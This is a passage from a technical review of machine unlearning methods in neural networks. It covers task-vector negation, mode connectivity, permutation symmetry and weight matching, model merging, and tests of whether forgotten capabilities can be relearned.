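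Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning did not fit this pattern. Lubana and colleagues designed it to make networks drop a shortcut, and it worked on their boxed images, where accuracy with the box in a random position was 73.4%, compared with 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted it by raising the loss at the midpoint of the path on both the retain and forget sets. Their version produced a higher barrier than any other method. It resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it did so less well than the two methods that moved the weights furthest. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that L2 distance predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the barrier did.

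An optimiser could raise a barrier without removing much of the capability. The method rewards high loss at points between the models, so a narrow ridge of high loss there is enough, even though fine-tuning can go around it.

Distance probably works better because an edit that moves the weights far has usually overwritten a lot. Weight Distortion, for example, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains on the retain set. The noise partly overwrites everything the network has learned, and the training rebuilds only what is needed for the retain set. This approximates retraining from scratch with less compute. If so, distance has no protective effect of its own.

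Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest accuracy on new images. These methods were also sensitive to their settings. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when the researchers reused its ResNet-18 settings on ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights.

Negation looks weak when judged by how far it moves the weights. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on 11 million weights has a length of about 66, while the task vectors that Zeng and colleagues measured in CLIP have lengths of roughly 2 to 3. Lengths in different networks aren't strictly comparable, but CLIP would need a very large λ to move as far, and performance on the retain set would drop long before that. If the pattern from CIFAR-10 carries over, a model edited by ordinary negation should relearn the capability easily.

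That condition is very uncertain. The comparison covers about a dozen methods on small image classifiers, and the methods differ in many ways besides distance. A correlation across methods doesn't establish that moving a given model further, along a direction such as −τ, would make it more resistant.

### Smooth paths between edited models

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) surveys such paths more broadly, mostly in language models. Its editing methods include NPO, which trains a model to make its old answers on the forget set less likely, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of that material, but they do not include negation.

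They first tested models at points along the straight line from the original model to the edited one. For much of the way, the models behaved almost like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only towards the end. On MUSE, a benchmark that asks models to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books, the models stopped reciting passages word for word before they became unable to answer questions about the content.

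A model that loses a capability late in the path may regain it by reversing only a small part of the edit. If the loss comes in the last fifth, for example, reversing that fifth could be enough. For negation, researchers can make the equivalent check by comparing the λ at which forget accuracy collapses with the λ they use in the final edit. The wider the gap, the more of the edit relearning would have to reverse.

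However, the late drop could partly be an effect of scoring. If the right answer leads its nearest rival by 8 logits and the full edit reduces that lead by 10 at a steady rate, the model's preferred answer changes only 80% of the way along the path, even though the lead shrinks from the start. Cheng and Amiri scored generated text on MUSE, where such thresholds are likely. A plot of the loss on the forgotten answers would show how much of the delay is due to scoring.

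Cheng and Amiri also drew straight lines between the weights of edited models and those of retrained reference models. With most methods, the forgetting scores did not stay smooth along the line, even when the models at both ends had kept their general abilities. Only NPO gave a smooth path. They infer that, unlike NPO, most methods make a model forget by a different mechanism from retraining.

The first half of that inference follows the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues, but the conjecture counts only barriers that remain after reordering the hidden units, and Cheng and Amiri don't report checking whether theirs do. The second half needs the converse, which Lubana and colleagues left open, so a smooth line doesn't establish that NPO resembles retraining, though it may.

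In their most practical result, they found a smooth path between two edited models and averaged the weights of those two and three evenly spaced models from the path. They tried this on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. A model edited with NPO alone soon regained the cybersecurity knowledge it had lost, while the averaged model was much more resistant to regaining it.

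Averaging also lowered accuracy on the forget set from 24.1% to 21.5%. Both scores are slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop isn't evidence of deeper forgetting. The fine-tuning result shows that averaging made the model more resistant to one kind of fine-tuning, but without a retrained model for comparison, it doesn't show whether the averaged model was close to erasure.

### Distance from the original or a smooth region

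Siddiqui and colleagues attribute resistance to the edited model's distance from the original, sometimes with a barrier between them. Cheng and Amiri attribute it to a smooth region with no barriers. These explanations can both be true because the first concerns the line from the original to the edited model, and the second concerns the line between two edited models. An edited model could be far from the original and also sit in a wide, flat region where all nearby models fail at the task.

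Distance is unlikely to explain the benefit of averaging. The average of several models can't be further from the original than the furthest of them, and it is usually closer. If the result holds up, averaging can make a model harder to retrain without moving it further from the original, unless the path between the two edited models curved far outward.

The gradient during relearning could explain both findings. Fine-tuning restores a capability quickly if the new data pushes the weights strongly in a direction that helps the old task. Overwriting the old features can weaken that push, as can being in a flat region, where the loss hardly changes between nearby points. Neither study reports this gradient, so this explanation is a guess.

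The two tests also differed in severity. Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on images from the original training set, which they found more effective than unfamiliar images. Cheng and Amiri used general text with no particular connection to the forget set. An averaged model might fail the harsher test. An easy way to check would be to average edited versions of ResNet-18 and compare them with the retrained reference.

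For anyone considering negation, the evidence on distance should count for more at present because it has a proper reference. But it can't justify simply increasing λ, because Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg both trained on the retain set as they moved the weights away from the original model. That training repaired some of the damage, and plain negation doesn't include it.

### From "connected" to "recoverable"

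Two linearly connected models may still relearn at different speeds. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited the language model Zephyr-7B using either the full WMDP forget set or a random 1%, 5% or 10% of it. They blended each model edited on a small subset with the model edited on the full set. Forgetting scores stayed roughly constant along every line, and the connection was almost perfect for the 5% and 10% subsets.

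Pal and colleagues took this as a sign that editing on the small subsets had worked as well as editing on the full set. But when they fine-tuned NPO-edited models on school mathematics problems, the models edited on small subsets regained their knowledge of biology faster, and regained more of it, than the one edited on the full set. The gap did not appear in every combination of method and data. Where it did, models that seemed to be in the same basin differed in how quickly and how much they relearned.

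Privacy scores varied even more. Cheng and Amiri followed a smooth path between two models edited with RMU to forget news articles. Recall scores for the articles hardly changed, but a measure of whether one can tell that the model trained on them swung across its full range, from +100 to −100, where 0 is ideal. A flat curve on one measure doesn't guarantee a flat curve on another, and the curve doesn't measure relearning speed either.

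The two-weight network allows an exact test of the inference. The table gives each network's distance from the original at (1, 1), the barrier on the line between them, and the number of training steps it needs to reach an output of at least 0.99.

| Network | Weights | Distance | Barrier | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight cut | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| After subtracting 4τ | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.13 | 0.01 | 6 |
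| Never trained | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.27 | 0.03 | 8 |
| After subtracting 10τ | (−1, −1) | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0 |

For the first three networks, the loss falls all the way along the line to the original. The network that was never trained has no capability to recover, yet it is connected to the original almost as well as the one that lost only its output weight. A loss that falls along the whole line therefore shows that a path to the capability exists, but not that the edited network is any further along it than an untrained network would be.

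The last network does the task as well as the original, even though it has by far the highest barrier, which would make it the best candidate for erasure by that measure. The barrier is so high because the straight line between the two networks passes through (0, 0), where the output is zero.

Distance does a little better. It ranks the first three networks correctly, much as it did the methods on CIFAR-10, but fails completely on the fourth, because flipping the signs of both weights moved the network a long way without changing what it does. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections has the same effect in a larger network.

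## Permutation symmetry and evidence from model merging

Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its function unchanged. Because of this property, called permutation symmetry, two networks can have a high loss barrier between them and still have exactly the same capabilities. Model merging gives another reason to doubt that a low score means a capability is gone, because some merged networks fail at tasks until researchers restore their performance without any retraining. The merging experiments add or average weights rather than subtract them, so they are only indirect evidence about subtraction.

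### Swapping two hidden units

A ReLU unit passes on its input if that input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Two such units are enough to build a network that returns whatever it receives:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

The first unit has input and output weights of 1 and responds to positive inputs. The second has input and output weights of −1 and responds to negative inputs. With the input weights listed first, the weight vector is (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the units changes it to (−1, 1, −1, 1), but the network still returns x.

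Each of the four weights has changed by 2, so the two vectors are √(4 × 2²) = 4 apart, the greatest possible distance between two vectors of length 2. Their midpoint is (0, 0, 0, 0), where the network outputs 0 for every input. With the loss ½(f(x) − x)² and an input of 1, the barrier is 0.5.

The swapped network has nothing to relearn, so, as with the two-weight network at (−1, −1), a large distance in weight space or a loss barrier doesn't show that an edit removed a capability.

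A curved path doesn't avoid the barrier here. The first unit's input weight has to go from 1 to −1, so it must pass through zero. At that point the unit outputs nothing, and the other unit can't respond to both positive and negative inputs. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result for linear networks, whose perfect solutions can fall into separate regions that become connected only after a reordering. In the toy network, a third, idle unit would remove the barrier, because it could replace one unit while that unit's input weight changed sign.

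Relearning tests need no correction for the order of the units. Gradient descent makes the same updates to a network with swapped units as to the original, only in different positions, so both networks learn at the same speed.

Multiplying both input weights by 10 and dividing both output weights by 10 also leaves the function unchanged, and it moves the weights by 12.8. But unlike permutation, this rescaling changes the sizes of the gradients, so the original and rescaled networks may learn at different speeds.

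Reordering is unlikely to explain a barrier between a model and its negated version. Subtracting λτ would swap two units only if λτ matched the difference between their weights in every entry. Reordering is more likely to be a problem when researchers compare an edited model with a reference trained from different random weights, because the reference will have its units in a different order.

### The conjecture that reordering removes barriers

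Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most loss barriers between independently trained networks come from differences in the order of their hidden units. Under this conjecture, if the networks are wide enough, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that they all lie in one basin, with no barrier on the straight line between any two of them.

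Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. For two such networks, some reordering of the hidden units makes the output of the blended network match the blend of the two networks' outputs, up to an error of order h^(−1/(2d + 4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here h is the number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving this error takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many hidden units. The theorem therefore gives little support for the conjecture in trained networks of ordinary size.

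Testing the conjecture directly means searching through possible orders of the units, and a single layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion. Entezari and colleagues instead compared the barriers between independently trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of one network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers were similar.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier between independently trained networks was about 0.90 in training error, which is as bad as guessing among ten classes. Barriers between reordered copies of one ResNet were similarly high. As in the two-unit network, a classifier and a copy that computes exactly the same function can therefore look as unrelated as two classifiers trained separately.

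Similar barriers are weaker evidence for the conjecture itself. Once a blended network is only guessing, the barrier can't rise much further, so its height can't show whether the original networks differ only in the order of their units or in other ways too.

### Matching units with Git Re-Basin

If order causes a barrier, restoring a common order should remove it. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed a fast way to do this that uses only the weights of the two networks:

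1. Start with both networks in their existing order and choose a hidden layer at random.
2. Score every pairing of a unit from the first network with a unit from the second. To get the score, multiply their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and add up the products. Units with similar connections score highly.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which standard algorithms can do exactly for a single layer.
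4. Reorder the second network's units to match, moving their connections with them.
5. Repeat for the other layers, and keep going through the network until no order changes.

In the two-unit example, a unit scores 1 + 1 = 2 with its counterpart and −2 with the other unit. The best pairing therefore undoes the swap, which reduces both the distance and the barrier to zero.

The algorithm always stops, usually within minutes, but it may miss the best overall order. Each layer's best order depends on the orders chosen for neighbouring layers, and finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching units by their activations on training data and learning the order by minimising the loss at the midpoint. Learning the order worked best but took far more computation.

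Weight matching removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it did so only after Ainsworth and colleagues made the network much wider, and on ImageNet they reduced the barrier by at most 67%. A remaining barrier doesn't prove that no suitable order exists, because ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible orders and the search examines very few of them. This makes the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues hard to apply, since a barrier that remains after matching may reflect either different mechanisms or a poor match.

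Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. The conjecture covers only solutions that stochastic gradient descent is likely to find, so the pair doesn't contradict it. Negation also puts a model at a point that no training run reached, so the conjecture doesn't cover that model either.

The conjecture may also be weaker than the single-basin picture implies. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), existing evidence shows that pairs of networks can be aligned, but not that a single reordering of each network's neurons aligns it with all the others at once. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer networks trained to imitate a fixed teacher network. The barrier that remained after reordering followed a double-descent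 curve, so it did not shrink steadily as the networks became wider.

Extra width can also largely remove a barrier without any matching of units. Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of independently trained networks, leaving the units in their existing order. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the averaged network lost only about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, and it still did well when they shuffled the units at random before averaging.

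The averaged network acts like an ensemble, which runs both networks and adds their outputs, but its signal weakens with depth. At layer ℓ, the signal is close to (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two networks' signals. After ten layers it is about a thousand times weaker than that sum, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged but makes the network far less confident. Multiplying the final logits by a suitable constant removes most of the rise in loss caused by averaging.

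The effect depends on the weight matrices having low rank, which means that each network uses only a few of the directions available in a wide layer. Two networks can then share the same weights without interfering much. An edited model and a retrained reference could therefore have no barrier between them just because both are very wide, even if they work differently.

### More symmetries in transformers

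*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes later evidence that a straight line between two networks' raw weights usually crosses a loss barrier, which often disappears once researchers account for symmetries. In transformers, these symmetries include much more than reordering units. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes several changes that leave the network's function intact.

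A transformer layer contains several attention heads, and their order doesn't matter. Within a head, attention depends on the product of the "query" and "key" weights, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads and adds to. Rotating this vector has no effect if the weights of every layer are rotated to match.

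Theus and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from different random starting weights and measured the barrier after several kinds of matching. The vision models classified CIFAR-10 images, and the language models were small versions of GPT-2 trained on books.

| Matching method | Barrier, vision models | Barrier, language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| By activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
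| By weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with reordering but no rotation of the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Most of the barrier between these transformers came from how their weights were arranged. The learned method needs training data because it adjusts the reordering and rotation to reduce the loss of blended models. It can't add a capability to either network, since each change preserves what that network computes. Researchers could therefore use it to compare an edited transformer with a retrained reference, though the models in these tests had only six layers.

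### Task vectors from another base model

The same symmetries affect subtraction when the task vector comes from a different base model. Each entry of τ changes one connection, and in another network the connection at that position may do something else.

In the two-unit network, subtracting τ from the swapped version can change the wrong output. Suppose fine-tuning adjusts only the output weights of the original network, so that an input of 1 gives 1.5 instead of 1. Only the first unit responds to that input, so τ = (0, 0, 0.5, 0). Subtracting 2τ from the swapped network changes its weights from (−1, 1, −1, 1) to (−1, 1, −2, 1). An input of 1, the intended target, still gives 1, but an input of −1 now gives −2 instead of −1.

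If we first reorder τ to match the swapped network, it becomes (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Subtracting twice this vector gives (−1, 1, −1, 0), so positive inputs give 0 and negative inputs still work. The edit now changes the right weight, but the input weight that detects positive numbers is intact, and fine-tuning has only one output weight to restore.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tested the effect of matching on full-size models. They fine-tuned one version of CLIP and added the resulting task vectors to another version with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Their method first pairs attention heads using quantities that don't depend on the order of units within a head, then matches the units inside each pair. This keeps the heads separate, because mixing their units would change the function the network computes.

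The table gives the new base model's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, after adding each vector at full strength.

| Task | New base model | Original vector | Matched vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.02% | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| Textures | 47.50% | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs | 43.42% | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| House numbers | 45.97% | −22.00 | +3.64 |

The unmatched vector for house numbers also lowered the score on a separate set of general images by 16.45 points. With matching, none of the four vectors changed that score by more than half a point. Subtracting an unmatched vector would probably reduce general performance in a similar way, since it would still change the wrong connections.

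Even the matched vectors transferred little of the capability. On every task except textures, fine-tuning had raised the first model's score well above 95%, but the best score in the new model was about 54%. The two base models may differ in more than the order of their units, or the search may have found a poor match. Subtracting a matched vector from another base model might therefore reduce its performance on the task only slightly.

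In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) had more success transferring the effects of fine-tuning than transferring its weight changes. Their method, ARIADNE, records how fine-tuning changed the first model's activations on a small set of inputs. It translates those changes into the second model's coordinates, then uses regression to find new weight changes that reproduce them.

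ARIADNE raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 73.9% to 84.5% when moving from a smaller CLIP model to a larger one. Two methods that transported the task vector itself gained 1.7 and 3.2 points. Even when two models share a capability, the weight change that strengthens it in one may have no close counterpart in the other.

### Restoring a blended network by rescaling

The midpoint between two networks can still perform poorly after their units are matched. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found that the signals inside blended networks often vary too little from one input to the next, a problem they call variance collapse. In the deepest layers, the signals can be almost constant, so they carry little information about the input.

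The cause is ordinary averaging. Let X_1 and X_2 be the signals of two matched units in the first layer, before the non-linear function, with equal variance V and correlation r. The variance of their average is

Var((X_1 + X_2)/2) = V(1 + r)/2

Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation r of about 0.4 between matched units, so averaging them leaves 70% of the original variance. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but further losses can build up in later ones. If each of ten layers kept 70%, less than 3% would remain.

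REPAIR rescales and shifts the activations of each unit in a blended network so that their mean and standard deviation match the averages for the two original networks. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a blended ResNet-18 from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the originals. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a blended ResNet-50 from below 1% to 56.5%, still about 20 points below the originals.

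Jordan and colleagues' correction required both original networks, a good match between their units and about 5,000 training examples, but no labels or further gradient descent. The correction adjusts only the strength and offset of each signal, so the blended weights must already have contained much of what the network needed to recognise the images. An ImageNet score below 1% was therefore poor evidence that the information had been lost.

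Variance collapse itself doesn't carry over to negation, because subtraction moves the weights outside the range between the two models. In the first layer, the negated model's signal is (1 + λ)X_0 − λX_ft, where X_0 comes from the starting model and X_ft from the fine-tuned one. If both have variance V and correlation r, the new variance is

V[1 + 2λ(1 + λ)(1 − r)]

This is never smaller than V. With λ = 1, it is 4% larger when r = 0.99 and 40% larger when r = 0.9. So negation tends to amplify first-layer signals. The formula doesn't cover later layers.

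The rescaling test can still detect suppression. Researchers could run unlabelled inputs through a negated model and reset each unit's mean and standard deviation to their values in θ_0. If performance on the forget set returned, the edit had only suppressed the capability, but if it didn't, the capability might still be recoverable in some other way.

The test would probably recover less in models such as CLIP, whose layer normalisation rescales signals for every input. Before correction, a blended ResNet-20 with layer normalisation scored 88.4%, while one with the more usual batch normalisation, which relies on stored averages, scored 34.7%. REPAIR brought both to 92.0%.

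### Recovering a task from a merged model with masks

Adding several task vectors to one base model also lowers accuracy on the individual tasks. In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) asked whether merging destroys the information each task needs or preserves it but lets the other tasks interfere with it.

They first ruled out overwriting by fine-tuning a different random eighth of CLIP's weights for each of eight image tasks, so that no two task vectors changed the same weight. The merged model kept only 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, almost the same as the 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. This loss came entirely from interference, a failure of weight disentanglement, since every task's changes were still present in full.

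After ordinary fine-tuning, the task vectors do overlap. To recover task t from their sum, τ_sum, Wang and colleagues built a mask that keeps some entries of the sum and sets the others to zero. The mask keeps an entry if

|τ_t| ≥ c|τ_sum − τ_t|

where they chose c for each task by its accuracy on held-out data. With c = 1, the rule simply picks whichever option is closer to the original entry. Suppose that entry is 0.06 and the other tasks add 0.02, for a sum of 0.08. Keeping the sum gives an error of 0.02 and dropping it gives 0.06, so the mask keeps it. If the other tasks add −0.10 instead, keeping the sum gives an error of 0.10, so the mask drops it.

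For 20 tasks, the merged ViT-B/32 averaged 60.6%. With a separate mask for each task, it reached 90.6%, compared with 91.3% for the separately fine-tuned models. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) also traces skills learned in fine-tuning to tiny regions of the weights, and adds those regions to the pretrained model without losing performance. If skills are this localized, subtracting a whole task vector may change many weights that hardly matter for the task.

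Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information for each task, but the masks themselves supply a lot of information. Building a mask requires the original task vector, and the storage figures imply that each mask contains about 90 million yes-or-no choices. With c = 1, every entry the mask keeps is either zero or has the same sign as in the original task vector, whatever the merged vector contains.

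If eight task vectors had independent, normally distributed entries of equal variance, the masked sum would have a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original vector. Replacing the sum with random noise of the same variance, and building the mask in the same way, would still give about 0.50, so most of the similarity would come from the mask. Real task vectors may overlap much less, in which case the merged vector would contribute more. Masking random noise in a real model would be a useful control.

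The choice of mask made a large difference in the 20-task experiment, where a simpler mask that kept the largest 10% of entries reached only 75.3%. The experiment with separate sets of weights is therefore clearer evidence that a model can perform badly on a task while retaining everything that fine-tuning added for it.

Masks are even less informative about negation. The edit is now −λτ, which differs from τ by (1 + λ)|τ| at each entry. This is larger than |τ| at every non-zero entry, so with c = 1 the mask drops all of them and returns the model to θ_0. Anyone who has τ and λ could do the same by adding λτ back. Recovering the capability this way shows that someone with the original vector can reverse the edit, but not how much of the capability the edited weights still hold.

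A mask would be more informative if testers chose it without using τ, for instance by using a few labelled examples to find which weights to reset. Choosing a mask that way is a form of training, so the test would need a retrained reference.

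## Experiments that subtract task vectors

When researchers subtract a task vector from a model, its score on the target task often falls sharply while its other scores barely change. Researchers measured the main results immediately after the edit, so they don't show how quickly the models would relearn the task. In one study, a simple classifier trained on the internal features of edited image models recovered the forgotten classes every time.

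### Toxic text and image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in December 2022. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they first fine-tuned a copy on online comments with high toxicity scores, which raised the share of outputs that a classifier rated as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the task vector from the original model, choosing λ on held-out data. This lowered the original model's share from 4.8% to 0.8%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

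Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments worked less well than subtracting the task vector, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed nothing, so the direction of the task vector mattered. However, the test only counted how often the model wrote toxic text by default in 1,000 samples, so it doesn't show whether the model was still able to write it.

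The CLIP experiments are closer to a test of capability. Ilharco and colleagues made a task vector for each of eight image tasks and subtracted the vectors one at a time. In the largest model, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but lowered the target average only to 60.9%, so general damage to the model can't explain most of the drop on the target tasks.

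The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.4% | 2.7% | 74.9% |
| Traffic signs | 50.6% | 6.5% | 72.2% |
| House numbers | 58.6% | 6.7% | 72.7% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 60.2% | 7.3% | 73.3% |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 71.0% | 19.7% | 72.9% |
| Textures | 55.4% | 26.7% | 72.2% |
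| Car models | 77.8% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Everyday scenes (SUN397) | 68.3% | 50.8% | 72.6% |

The MNIST score is below chance, since guessing without looking at the images would score at least 8.9%, the share of the rarest digit in the test set. A below-chance score is evidence against erasure, but it is weaker evidence here than on a test of facts, because even an untrained network responds differently to different shapes.

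Negation worked worst on everyday scenes and car models, which look most like ImageNet pictures. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that overlap with ImageNet's classes was limiting how much they could subtract, so they removed the overlapping classes from the ImageNet test. Accuracy after negation stayed at 32.0% for cars and fell only slightly for scenes, to 48.1%. More likely, these tasks depend on features that CLIP uses for most photographs, which the edit can't weaken much without also harming ImageNet accuracy.

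### Choosing λ

Ilharco and colleagues tested 21 values of λ between 0 and 1 on CLIP, requiring each model to keep at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. For the largest model, the minimum was 71.7%. Subtracting the MNIST vector left ImageNet accuracy well above this minimum, so the search had probably reached its maximum of λ = 1.

This rule subtracts as much as the retain set allows, regardless of the forget score. In *Unmerge* (2026), Tang, Tan and Khanna tested nearly the opposite rule for their own version of subtraction, taking the smallest λ that brought accuracy on the forget set to 1% or less. For one group of classes, their rule picked the λ that best matched the retrained model's accuracy in five of six settings and came close in the sixth.

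The smallest-λ rule subtracts the task vector at the smallest scale, λ, that makes the model's answers wrong. The rule is practical because it needs no retrained model, and it limits the damage to other tasks. But a low score on the forget task can't establish that the capability was erased rather than suppressed.

The search can also take a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on the forget set varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate. Each fine-tuned model needs its own search, so trying 20 values of λ for each of 30 models takes 600 evaluations.

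### Combining the vectors of several fine-tunes

Kim and colleagues designed NegMerge to use all of these fine-tuned models instead of discarding all but the best. For each weight, it compares the changes in their task vectors. If all the changes are in the same direction, NegMerge keeps their average, and otherwise it sets the entry to zero. For example, if three fine-tunes change one weight by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, the merged entry is 0.05. If they change another weight by 0.06, −0.01 and 0.04, the merged entry is 0. NegMerge then subtracts the merged vector in the usual way, searching for λ only once.

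The idea is that the forget set causes the changes that all the fine-tuned models share, while differences in settings cause the rest. Chance does not explain the agreement among 30 vectors. If the signs were random, all 30 would agree on about one weight in 540 million, but they agreed on 7% to 10% of the weights in the smaller ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

With the same 95% rule for λ, NegMerge lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks to 20.8% in ViT-B/32, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector. In the largest CLIP model, the averages were 17.3% with NegMerge and 19.2% with the best single vector. Linearised fine-tuning lowered the ViT-B/32 average much further, to 8.9% with a single vector and 8.0% with NegMerge.

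Kim and colleagues also tried subtracting only the entries whose signs differed across the vectors. On car models, this lowered accuracy from about 60% to 40.2%, compared with 27.4% when they subtracted the entries whose signs matched. The entries with differing signs therefore also affect the task, and NegMerge leaves those weights unchanged. Changing fewer weights protects other tasks, but it may also leave more of the capability for fine-tuning to build on.

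As further evidence of forgetting, Kim and colleagues show heat maps of the image regions that influence the model's answer. After NegMerge, the map for an image of a cloud no longer highlights the cloud. These maps depend on how the network's features affect the final answer, so they can't show whether the network still detects the cloud without using that information in its answer.

The NegMerge paper also tests the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a random 10% of the training images as the forget set. A model retrained without those images classified 94.8% of them correctly, compared with 94.9% for plain negation and 96.6% for NegMerge. NegMerge was closer to the retrained model overall, mainly because it reduced accuracy on other images less and better matched the retrained model on a privacy test. But accuracy on such a forget set is weak evidence about erasure, because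 a model that remembers every image scores only about five points higher than one that has never seen them.

### Building the vector from layer inputs

Plain negation and NegMerge both get their vectors by fine-tuning on the forget set, which also changes weights that other tasks use. Tang and colleagues instead look for the part of an existing task vector that acts on the forget set and subtract only that part.

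Their method relies on how a layer learns. Each training step changes a layer's weights by a product of an error signal and the layer's inputs. The accumulated change therefore acts mostly along directions that those inputs occupy. In the deeper layers, inputs from the forget set lie mostly along a few directions. The method works on one layer at a time:

1. Run the forget and retain images through the trained network and record the inputs to the layer.
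2. Find a small set of directions that describes the forget inputs, and another that describes the retain inputs.
3. Find the forget vector τ_F that covers as much as possible of the weight change along the forget directions, with penalties for acting on the retain directions and for being large.
4. Subtract λτ_F from the trained weights.

Write τ_m for the layer's full task vector, and P_F and P_R for projections that keep only the part of a weight change acting on the forget and retain directions. The third step minimises

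‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + a‖τ_F P_R‖² + b‖τ_F‖²

where a and b set the strength of the penalties. The solution includes a fraction 1/(1 + b + as²) of the original weight change along each forget direction, where s measures overlap with the retain directions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.

In one of Tang and colleagues' settings, a = 5, b = 0.5 and λ = 2.5. Along a direction that only the forget images use, the edit subtracts 2.5/1.5, or 167%, of the weight change from training. Along a fully shared direction, it subtracts 2.5/6.5, or 38%. The edit therefore moves the weights past their starting point along directions that only the forget images use, much as ordinary negation does along all directions. Tang and colleagues attribute the need for this overshoot to parts of the forget signal that lie outside the chosen directions.

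The method was tested on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. Each forget set was a group of five classes, such as trees or aquatic mammals. The table gives averages over three groups and includes plain negation and NegMerge, each with its own tuned λ.

| Model | Forgotten classes | Kept classes | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
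| Plain negation | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% |
| NegMerge | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |
| *Unmerge* | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% |

*Unmerge* nearly matches the retrained model's accuracy, but this depends on having the right starting weights. When Tang and colleagues calculated the task vector from a different ImageNet checkpoint, the edit failed badly because the vector then included the difference between two separate pretraining runs.

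In another test, one version of the edit weakened tree recognition as a whole, although the forget set was only half the training images of each kind of tree. A model retrained without those images scored 74% on them and 100% on the half it had trained on. The edited model scored 72% on the forgotten half and 73% on the other.

### How close the edit comes to retraining

Tang and colleagues also compared the edited weights with the retrained ones. They measured the difference between the two task vectors as a fraction of the length of the retrained vector, averaged over layers. For the network that started from ImageNet weights, this fraction was 0.751 before the edit and between 0.750 and 0.754 after it, so subtraction brought the weights essentially no closer to the retrained ones.

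That doesn't mean the edit failed, because two retrained models that saw the data in different orders differed by 0.72 to 0.73. When training started from random weights, even two retrained models had almost unrelated weights. Weight distance therefore can't show whether an edit has reproduced the effect of retraining.

Answer probabilities are more informative than accuracy. Tang and colleagues measured how far the edited model's probabilities on the forgotten images diverged from the retrained model's, where zero means identical. The best version of their method scored 5.3, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 for three gradient-based methods. Another version got only 0.1% of the forgotten images right, almost the same as the retrained model, but its probabilities diverged the most, at 7.2.

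Tang and colleagues also left the trained network unedited and blocked the classes it was supposed to forget from its answers. This matched the retrained model on their combined accuracy score and their privacy test, so an edit can pass both without removing anything.

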